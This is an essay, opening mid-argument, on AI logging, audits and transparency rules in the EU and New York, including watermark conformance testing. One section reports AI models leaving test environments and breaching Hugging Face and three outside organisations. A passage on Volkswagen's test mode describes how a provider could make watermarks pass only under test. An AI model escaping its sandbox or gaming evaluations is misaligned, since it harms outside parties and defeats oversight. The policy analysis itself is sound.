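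A formal audit might not catch the problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns record-keeping into a set of checks. To pass the one on operational logs, a system needs logging in place, with records that support the Act's requirements. A hurried auditor could pass the thin log. The paper's other checks, on version control and on the history of models and datasets, are more demanding, but they concern the system's development and wouldn't reveal the skipped column either.

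### What a hash chain proves

Firms often advertise tamper-evident logs, and the usual technique is a hash chain. The software computes a short digest of each entry together with the digest of the entry before it:

*hₙ* = H(*eₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*),

where *eₙ* is entry number *n* and H is a function whose output changes completely if any part of its input changes. Suppose somebody at the Porto firm later alters entry 500 from 41 points to 31. Its digest no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it. The culprit could recompute every digest from 500 onwards, so the chain needs an outside witness. If the software sends the latest digest to an independent party every night, the recomputed chain won't agree with the copy that party holds.

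This protects well against later changes and takes few resources, but the chain can only preserve what the software writes. If a fault had recorded 41 points when the model returned 61, the chain would preserve the wrong number. If the software had written no entries for 37 applicants, the entries for the other 1,163 would still form a valid chain. Somebody could also cut off the last few entries before the nightly digest went out, and the rest would still verify.

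A hash chain helps to show that a log is authentic, but not that it is true. Prospective buyers may miss the difference because the word "integrity" has two meanings. In everyday security talk, it often means only that nobody has changed the data. CEN's draft on logging, following an older information security standard, defines it as "accuracy and completeness", which a hash chain alone can't provide.

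The system's design has to ensure that the record is complete. One approach is to make the software write each entry before it acts and refuse to act if the write fails, so that a rejection without an entry is impossible unless somebody bypasses the software. A count from a separate system, such as the recruitment inbox, is a useful second check. It is harder to check that the entries are true. For some fields, the authority can rerun the case and compare the results, but a rerun can't show whether recruiter 17 read the CV.

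### When several agents make one decision

Few firms have had to prove compliance with Article 12, because it doesn't apply until December 2027. The 2025 and 2026 research on logging is therefore largely proposals. Much of it deals with AI agents, for which keeping one log per system works badly.

Suppose the Porto firm replaces its tool with four agents from different companies. One reads the CVs, one looks up the applicants' former employers, one ranks the applicants, and one writes the rejection emails. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) specifies six properties that a logged decision needs if it is to be reconstructed later. The paper suggests that this specification can inform compliance with Article 12 where a system follows fixed rules, or mixes rules with a model. With agents, it finds that the specification runs into "decision diffusion", where the decision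 is spread across several agents' logs and no single log captures all of it.

In the Porto case, each company might keep an excellent log for six months and comply with Article 19, which covers only the logs under its own control. The authority would still have four files that identify the same applicant by different names. The paper suggests a protocol for tracing a decision from one agent to the next but leaves the formal specification to future work. Giving each application one reference number, and requiring every agent to copy it into its log entries, would be much simpler and would already help. Somebody could then compare the four logs, though this wouldn't fix an agent's poor log.

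*Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a provider controls the log, whereas a person who runs an agent on a home computer is provider, deployer and overseer at once. The paper proposes software that would give the owner a tamper-evident record of every action the agent took on that machine. The legal gap is smaller than the paper suggests, since most agents that people run at home for private purposes aren't high-risk systems and their owners aren't deployers. But a self-employed recruiter who screens CVs with such an agent would face this problem, and would have to rely on a log that nobody else could vouch for.

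### The case for thin logs

Firms have good reasons to record less, and data protection is the strongest. Under the GDPR, they may process only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. A log that copied all 1,200 CVs would hold home addresses, photographs and perhaps details of illness, which would be useful to thieves as well as investigators. Article 19 allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum.

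This argument applies more to copying data into a log than to recording the decision. Under the GDPR, data must be necessary for a purpose, and the AI Act makes tracing decisions one such purpose. The list of jobs that the file reader extracted is necessary for tracing a decision, but a photograph isn't. The fuller log in the example holds only a digest of the CV and a pointer to it, so the firm can delete the CV on schedule without changing the log or breaking a hash chain built on it.

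After the deletion, the authority can no longer rerun the case from the firm's records. But if the applicant has kept the file she sent, its digest will show that the system read that file. This works only if the file is identical. If she has opened and resaved it, the digest will probably differ even though the words are the same.

The conflict is sharper over how long to keep records than over what they contain. If national law gave applicants a year to bring a claim, a firm that deleted everything after six months would meet the AI Act's minimum but destroy the evidence. If it kept everything for ten years in case somebody complained, it would hold data on about 1,200 people for the sake of a few disputes. A sensible compromise is to match retention to the deadline for claims and keep entries longer only for cases in dispute. The AI Act doesn't clearly require this, but it permits it,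 because six months is a minimum and the period has to suit the system's purpose.

Trade secrets are a much weaker reason. A log that stays in the firm discloses nothing to competitors, and the law can protect secrets when an authority asks to see it. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which lists providers' duties for AI systems in human resources, notes that authorities must treat the information they receive as confidential. Secrecy is a real obstacle only further up the supply chain. If the maker of the language model won't tell the screening company which version answered a request, the company can't log the version and can at most insist on that information in the contract.

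The burden of logging depends on the system. CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 says that logging "can reduce the performance and increase the footprint" of an AI system. For CV screening, the burden is trivial, since a million entries of 10 kilobytes each come to 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But a hundred cameras that each record 4 megabits per second produce about 4.3 terabytes of video a day, or nearly 800 terabytes in six months. That volume is a good reason to keep less, and the Act's list for biometric systems requires only the inputs that led to a match.

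Logs can also change the behaviour they record. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping can have good or bad effects, which may themselves need to be addressed. If recruiter 17 knows that managers review every override, and has to give a reason for an override but only two words for a confirmation, the safest course is to agree with the machine. The log would then discourage the human oversight it was meant to show. Asking for reasons for a random sample of confirmations as well would make agreement slightly less comfortable.

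A firm that suspects its decisions are unfair may also prefer a log that can't be used to prove it, though it is unlikely to say so in its documentation. AESIA lists support in litigation among the benefits of good records, which is a benefit to firms whose decisions are fair.

### Generative systems outside the high-risk class

The provider of the image generator that made the fan's picture of the footballer has no logging duty under Article 12, because an ordinary image generator isn't a high-risk system. The European Commission's Code leaves output logging optional, disclaims any general commitment to keep prompts, and asks signatories for only a high-level account of their compliance process. It also discourages them from adding privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information to the signed metadata. If the footballer complains about the picture, the provider may have no record of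 the request that produced it.

This is a defensible choice, given the privacy risks of archiving what people ask for. The high-risk rules cover far fewer systems, and the person who needs the record in those cases is usually someone the system has assessed.

The boundary between the two regimes is less clear in practice. Suppose the Porto firm skips the screening tool, and a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to pick the best ten. Because the chatbot's maker didn't offer it for recruitment, the firm may well become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the logging duty. But the firm has only a chat history, which the recruiter can delete with one click.

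A minimal log would be enough for the marking duty itself. For each output, the provider could record the time, the type of content, the marking technique and the result of an automatic check that the mark was present. The log wouldn't need prompts or user names. If a software update switched off the watermark for a weekend, the provider could tell the authority when the fault began and how many images were unmarked. Article 50 doesn't require such a log, and without one the provider may never notice the fault.

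## What regulators could do with the disclosures they received

Suppose the provider of the image generator does keep a minimal log. It finds that its watermark was off for a weekend and tells the authority that 400,000 pictures went out unmarked. The authority now has a disclosure, but oversight takes more than that. It consists of at least five abilities:

- finding a problem
- attributing it to a particular firm, system and version
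- checking the firm's account against evidence that the firm doesn't control
- compelling the firm to supply more information
- securing a correction.

Because the provider confessed, the authority doesn't have to find the fault or trace it to a provider. But it still has only the provider's word that the fault lasted a weekend and didn't start in March. Article 50 is too new for there to be evidence of how authorities handle this problem. But New York City's law on hiring tools, the EU's rules for online platforms and the newer rules on training data have all produced enough filings to examine.

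### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 250 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the women's ratio is 15% divided by 25%, or 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it once it posts the number, though it may still be breaking older laws against discrimination.

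The audit also misses problems that affect all groups equally. If the Porto firm hired in New York, its file reader might skip the right-hand column of men's and women's CVs equally often. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the rejected transport planner would learn nothing from it.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may exclude some historical data from the audit, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected published audits while building software to help employers comply. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems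 that other cities should avoid.

#### Missing audits that nobody could interpret

The best-known early study is *Null Compliance*, which Lucas Wright and colleagues published in 2024. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The study doesn't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to count. The employer makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

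In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of potential non-compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed. These violations are unproven, but the gap is too large to be a matter of judgment.

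DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, three-quarters of their calls about such tools never reached the department.

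Even a perfect complaint hotline would have caught few violations, because applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, especially when the employer hasn't posted a notice. The worst offenders are therefore the least likely to attract complaints, and an agency that waits for complaints can mistake a lack of them for compliance.

The department has some power to secure corrections, but mainly of paperwork. It can seek a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts separately. Local Law 144 penalises a missing audit or notice, but not the bias that an audit reveals. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so employers should expect closer reviews.

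### Platform moderation: millions of records

By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act produced too many filings. A platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send a version without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

These statements are machine-readable. If a social network took down the fan's picture of the footballer, the statement would record the type of restriction, whether the reason was illegality or the network's own terms, and whether software had detected the picture or made the decision. It wouldn't include the picture itself, so a researcher could count the network's removals but couldn't judge whether this one was right.

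Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the networks' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and saw some gains in transparency, but thought compliance was still a problem because the database's structure left platforms so much discretion.

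Comparing two accounts by the same firm takes little effort and is useful for finding problems, but it isn't quite an independent check. A contradiction shows that at least one account is wrong but not which one, and a platform that made the same mistake in both would pass. Checking whether either account is accurate requires a sample of the moderated posts or access to the platform's internal records, and the Commission can demand such records from the largest platforms.

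Both studies cover the first months, when platforms were still adapting their software. The Commission has since introduced common templates for transparency reports and matched the database's categories to them, so comparisons should now be easier.

### The decision against X

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public repository of the advertisements they show, so that people can find out what an advertisement contained, who paid for it and how the platform targeted it. X had a repository, which it could present as evidence of compliance.

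On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. About €35 million of this was for X's advertising repository. The Commission found that the repository lacked critical information, including the content and topic of advertisements and the legal entity paying for them. X had also built in obstacles, such as excessive delays in processing requests, which in the Commission's view undermined the repository's purpose. The rest of the fine was for the misleading blue checkmark that users could buy and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

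An election researcher trying to find out who paid for a party's advertisements might have waited a long time for a file that didn't name the payer. The Commission could establish this by using the repository as a researcher would, without X's cooperation and without inspecting an algorithm or guessing at motives.

Getting X to correct the problems has been slower. The Commission opened its proceedings in December 2023, so the decision took nearly two years. The Commission then gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan for the repository and researchers' access, and could impose periodic penalties if X didn't comply. In February 2026 X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court. The court could disagree with the Commission about how much a repository must contain, so the decision isn't yet settled precedent.

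### Summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Providers must follow the AI Office's six-page template, which covers the model, its data sources and how the provider processed the data. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

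In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) reported that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had still not published summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January after an exhaustive search. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, presents a method for grading the summaries with 242 questions. Some questions measure transparency, or whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The others measure usefulness, or whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

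The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the paper's three authors work, has continued the count:

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| Early December | 80 | 46 |

The number of summaries doubled after enforcement began, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but the lab was also tracking more models. If each summary covered one model, about two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one in August, and a slightly smaller share did in December. These shares are rough because some summaries cover a whole family of models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

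#### What a novelist could learn

A novelist who posted chapters on her website in 2019 might want to know whether a model trained on them. Many public summaries name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions. If a summary gave the version number, she could check whether that crawl included her site. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers left the version out.

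A site owner could also look for her site among the domains that the provider itself crawled, which the template asks it to list. According to the lab, no provider had named specific websites. Some also left out the name of their crawler, which a site owner needs to block it. Other entries were too vague to rely on. Anthropic wrote that "some data" ran up to a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which doesn't establish whether it does.

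The template is partly to blame. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised it for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on datasets. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that providers had to list the top 10% of crawled domains, but that it was unclear whether this meant 10% for each type of content or overall. These ambiguities can explain why a list is too short, but not why it is missing altogether.

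AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the lab had graded 64 summaries by December. For usefulness, 27 received a D+ or lower and only 11 received a B+ or higher. All the graded models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a D+. The seven summaries with the top grade came from four smaller developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. A developer that trains only on licensed or open data has less to hide and probably finds the template easier to complete, but the grades show that it can be completed well.

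A low grade doesn't establish that a provider broke the law, because the researchers chose the 242 questions themselves and a court might require less detail. Their method is also much better at finding gaps than lies. A provider that omitted a pirated library from an otherwise complete summary could still get an excellent grade.

The AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it won't assess individual works or check whether a provider used specific content. The novelist would have to prove in court that the provider used her chapters, and the summary that might have helped her doesn't name the crawl.

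The office has started to use its powers to compel information. In August 2026 it asked more than 30 firms how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had also contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. If a firm ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second, and the firm risks a fine if it ignores that too.

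#### California's version

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post similar documentation since 1 January 2026. They must describe their datasets at a high level, including the sources or owners, whether any of the data is under copyright and whether it contains personal information. The novelist would learn little from a truthful "yes" to the copyright question, because almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text.

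AB 2013 has no official template, so the documents are hard to compare, and large developers could respond with short descriptions of broad categories. The law also names no authority to check the documents and sets no specific penalty. xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it.

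*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an idea of the starting point for both laws. Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The index had added new questions and companies, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test.

### The cases side by side

The table shows how the European and New York cases measure up against the five abilities. It excludes AB 2013 because that law gives no authority a defined role.

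| Ability | Local Law 144 | Moderation records | X's repository | EU training summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a problem | Poor, if the employer posts nothing | Good for patterns, poor for single decisions | Good | Good for gaps, poor for false entries |
| Attribute it | Good, once an audit is posted | Good | Good | Mixed, as some summaries cover whole model families |
| Check the firm's account | Poor | Partial, mostly against the firm's own reports | Good | Poor |
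| Compel information | Little sign of use | Strong for the largest platforms | Strong | Strong since August 2026 |
| Secure a correction | Limited to missing audits and notices | Possible, but slow | Ordered, with a court challenge pending | Too early to tell |

Attributing a disclosure to a firm is easiest, because most filings name the firm. Checking a disclosure independently is hardest, because a bias audit or a training summary describes something that stays inside the firm. X's repository is the exception, since the required artifact was itself a tool that outsiders could try.

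### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act gives authorities stronger powers over high-risk systems than over image generators. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the provider's training and testing data. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and its other tests have proved insufficient. Once the high-risk rules apply to the CV-screening tool in Porto, the authority could ask the provider for the file reader's test results and, if these didn't explain the missing jobs, for its code.

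These provisions don't cover an ordinary image generator, but authorities can use the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. They can require documents and technical information, inspect premises without notice, and obtain product samples under a cover identity. To test an image generator, an official could simply open an account under another name, make 1,000 pictures, compress them and count how many the provider's detector recognises.

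Compliance with Article 50(2) is easier to check than a bias audit, because the authority can produce its own evidence. Text watermarks are harder to check because most people can't use the detectors, but signatories to the Code promise under Measure 4.4 to give authorities access on request.

The other half of Measure 4.4 is weaker. It requires signatories to hand over only the documentation from Measure 4.1, a high-level description of how they carried out the European Commission's Code. The Code requires tests under a separate measure, 4.2, and Measure 4.4 doesn't mention the results. A signatory could therefore describe its process and leave out test results showing that its watermark failed. The authority can still demand those results under its general powers, but it has to know enough to ask for them.

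A false disclosure carries more legal risk than a vague one. A firm that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provider that claimed a detection rate of 99% when its tests had found 60% could be fined even if a 60% rate were lawful.

Regulators would struggle most to identify who made an unmarked picture. A mark names its provider or at least leads to the provider's detector, but an unmarked picture on a social network could come from any generator. The more completely a provider fails to mark its pictures, the less evidence each one carries of who made it. An authority that wants to catch such a provider has to list the generators and test each one, because it can't trace suspicious pictures back to their source.

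### Who would do the checking

Testing generators one by one takes staff. In the months before the enforcement powers of the European Commission's AI Office began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office now supervises marking by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, handles the training summaries, and monitors the most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks, so few of the 40 probably have time to test watermarks.

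Member states had to designate national authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. The Act requires these authorities to have enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, and member states must report on the authorities' resources every two years, but a unit with two lawyers and no engineer can still be designated. It is unclear how many countries have an authority that could test an image watermark today.

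Small authorities can at least get help from outside experts. The rules for the AI Act's scientific panel, published on EUR-Lex, let national authorities ask its independent experts for support if the request is necessary and proportionate. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are especially valuable because they can supply what a provider's admission left out. An engineer might know, for example, that the watermark has been off since March.

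The public enforcement cases concern general-purpose models, and none involves Article 50. That isn't surprising, since older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. So nobody yet knows how an authority will interpret "effective" when a provider has money at stake.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most closely watched test of the AI Office's powers concerns security breaches by AI models, not marks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

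Both firms gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office thus moved from reading what the firms offered to deciding what they must supply, a step New York's department seldom took.

The office had sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, asking leading developers how they secure their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how each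 firm had changed its risk assessment and its security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could follow in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A regulation in force since August 2026 would govern any investigation. The regulation covers access to models for technical evaluation, the appointment of independent experts and the procedure for imposing fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

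The Commission has done well at compelling information, one of the five abilities. It played a smaller part in finding the problem, because the firms disclosed the incidents themselves. Its ability to check their accounts is uncertain. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

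An incident with an outside victim is easier to verify than most of what happens in a laboratory. Hugging Face has its own server logs, and investigators can compare them with OpenAI's account. If an agent leaves its test environment without breaking into anything, the developer may have the only record.

#### The research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so on this reading the Commission has no authority over them under the Act.

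The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent breaking into a real company seems to fit the phrase, but it isn't obviously a trial under that definition, because neither developer intended its agent to attack anyone.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. Sources made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 52 also supports this argument, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before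 the model is on the market.

The lawyers could answer that Article 55 binds only providers whose models are already on the market, and that "development" refers to how those models came about. This answer is strongest for a model the firm never releases. It is much weaker if the escaped model, or an earlier version of it, was already on the market, because the firm then had duties regarding the model regardless of what its staff were doing at the time.

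The purpose of the exemption also favours the Commission. The exemption lets researchers experiment without the paperwork required for a product, on the assumption that nobody outside is affected, but Hugging Face was affected. Still, there is a limit to how loosely the text can be read to serve its purpose when a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover is at stake, and a court may have to decide.

The dispute also affects access to records. If the exemption applies, both firms handed over their documents voluntarily, and a firm could decline next time.

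### When the filing gives the authority its case

The decision against X is the best evidence that filings are more than show. The law required a working repository, and X's didn't work as required, so the Commission didn't have to prove that a particular advertisement had misled voters or that X meant to hide who paid for it. Without that requirement, the Commission would have had to start with the harm, which is far harder to trace and prove.

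A detector under Article 50(2) could serve the same function. Suppose a provider publishes a detector that takes two days to return a result and reports only "signal class B". An official can submit a marked picture, save the reply and show that the result is neither prompt nor clear. The provider can't object that the test was unfair, because the official used the tool as the public would. The fault in the filing is then the breach, so the official doesn't need to find anyone who was deceived.

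A published claim can help even if it is wrong, because journalists and competitors can test a statement such as "our watermark survives ordinary compression." Under the Code, signatories must follow up substantiated shortcomings that outsiders report to them, so a provider that ignored a good test disproving its claim would also fail to meet that requirement.

But if a filing can become evidence, firms have a reason to file as little as possible. A New York employer that posted an impact ratio of 0.6 for women published a figure that could help support a rejected applicant's discrimination claim, while one that posted nothing was likely to escape attention. The Law Society of Ireland similarly warns that training summaries may expose providers to lawsuits in other countries. That risk could explain why well-resourced firms describe their data so vaguely, but so could a wish to protect trade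 secrets.

The penalty for failing to disclose therefore has to be at least as certain as the risk a company takes by disclosing candidly. X could hardly have gained by closing its repository, because that would have immediately put it in clear breach. New York's law doesn't penalise silence as reliably, because employers decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them and keep their reasons private. Article 50(2) is closer to X's situation, because a company that sells an image generator in the EU can't easily deny that its product generates images, and an official with an ordinary account can check within minutes whether those images carry a readable mark.

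## What better conformance tests would require

Checking that an image generator marks its pictures is easy, but finding out whether the marks work well enough requires a conformance test, a defined procedure for deciding whether a product meets a stated requirement. Article 50 has no official test, so each provider designs and runs its own and decides what counts as a good result.

### Who does the testing

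People use "audit" loosely for four quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What the tester can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | The provider | Everything | The provider picks the test and can keep a bad result quiet |
| Independent audit | An outside expert, whom the provider usually pays | Whatever the provider opens up, including keys | The auditor wants to be hired again |
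| Certification | An accredited body, using a published standard | The version that the provider submits | The product may change after the certificate |
| Regulator-run testing | The authority | What any customer sees, plus documents it demands | It takes staff, and key management stays out of sight |

Self-testing is worth keeping, even though outsiders should put little trust in the results, because it can catch brief faults that other checks miss. If an image generator's watermark fails for one weekend, a provider that checks a few outputs every hour will notice on Saturday morning. An auditor who comes once a year will probably miss the fault unless someone logged it. A certificate issued in March will remain valid during the failure, and the authority will catch it only if it happens to buy images that weekend.

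### What signatories must do now

Commitment 4 of the European Commission's Code relies on self-testing. Under Measure 4.2, signatories test their marks and detectors before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, they use internal benchmarks and industry practice. They may bring in independent experts, especially to attack the marks, or test in a regulatory sandbox under an authority's supervision, but the Code requires neither.

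The Code limits this freedom a little. As far as possible, signatories must test on items they didn't use to develop the system, and they must include content without their own mark. But they decide which attacks are plausible enough to try. They must also "report on" the performance of their marks, although Measure 4.2 doesn't specify a recipient.

A small provider may rely on tests by the company whose model or watermark it uses. This saves money, but the tests may not fit the product. If a greeting-card app shrinks every picture to a third of its size, the model maker's results for full-size pictures are poor evidence that the detector will work on the cards. The app's maker remains responsible, and could discover the problem in an afternoon by testing a few dozen cards.

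The European Commission notes on its main page about the Code that different authorities will individually assess the methods of firms that haven't signed it. Without a common test, a Portuguese and a Polish authority could reach opposite conclusions about the same watermark.

### Benchmarks and standards so far

The AI Office can endorse a benchmark after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories. The European Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, but still described the launch as upcoming in its list of signatories, last updated on 18 November. It is unclear whether either task force has met.

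In September, Nemecek and colleagues looked at two other possible sources of a common test for text watermarks: guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Commission's power to make binding rules if a code proves inadequate. Neither had yet produced a protocol specific enough to run.

Harmonised standards won't fill the gap soon. The European Commission's draft request to the standards bodies covers Articles 9 to 15, which apply to high-risk systems. A 2025 overview from the Council of the EU lists work on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, but nothing on marking outputs. Even this work is late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed it up. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*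 (2025), a European trade union publication, reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A standard for Article 50 would probably need some of the same experts.

Some existing standards cover related questions, but a provider could follow all of them and still have a watermark that disappears in every upload. C2PA and a draft international standard, ISO 22144, cover provenance metadata. EN 301 549, a European accessibility standard, can help a provider test whether a blind person can use its detector.

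Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that, after six standard transformations, a detector should still find 70% of marked items with a false-positive rate of no more than 0.01%. On the benchmark they built of 12,000 images, recordings and videos, their best combination of methods found 92% of marked items after ordinary processing such as compression and cropping, but only 41% after deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. They ran these tests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the limit they propose, so it remains unknown whether any system would meet their standard.

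A single number also doesn't suit all kinds of content. After ordinary alterations, the best image watermarks are still detected in far more than 70% of images, while the published text watermark is detected in barely half that share of 200-token passages.

### Volkswagen's test mode

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that could detect an official emissions test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, a car follows a known driving cycle on rollers, and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched such a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide were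 affected.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road test wasn't simply too hard.

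An AI provider could build a test mode with much less effort, because the strength of a watermark is often just a setting. Its software could raise the strength for prompts from a published benchmark, or for an account registered to an authority. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this. But a provider can get a similar result without intending to deceive anyone. It might tune its watermark on the benchmark until the watermark works well only there, or test a research version when the app customers use recompresses every picture.

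A test should therefore be unannounced, use items that nobody has published, and run on the product that people can actually buy.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Nemecek and colleagues sort claims about text watermarks by what it would take to settle them.

| What would settle the claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | The watermark adds no hidden characters | Inspection of the text, character by character |
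| The provider's help | The watermark doesn't make Claude's answers worse | Claude's answers with and without it |
| New institutions | The provider doesn't give each customer a separate key | An independent audit of how it assigns keys |

The claim about quality also partly belongs in the first row, because anyone can test the published method on an open model. The paper makes five proposals to close these gaps, and a provider could carry out two of them on its own.

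#### What a provider could release now

One proposal is for providers to release matched outputs, which are answers to the same prompts with and without the watermark. Producing them takes little more than switching a setting, so cost is a weak reason to refuse. The tester should choose the prompts, because a provider could pick 500 on which the watermark does no harm. The tester also needs a second set of unmarked answers as a baseline.

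Providers would release these with a detector that reports its score and threshold. A bare "yes" doesn't show how close a text came to failing. If paraphrasing lowers a text's score from 6.0 to 2.1 and the threshold is 2.0, the text still counts as marked, but another small edit will probably make the detector miss it. Scores would also help someone trying to remove the mark, so it makes sense to give them to accredited testers before the public. The paper mentions such limited access as an option.

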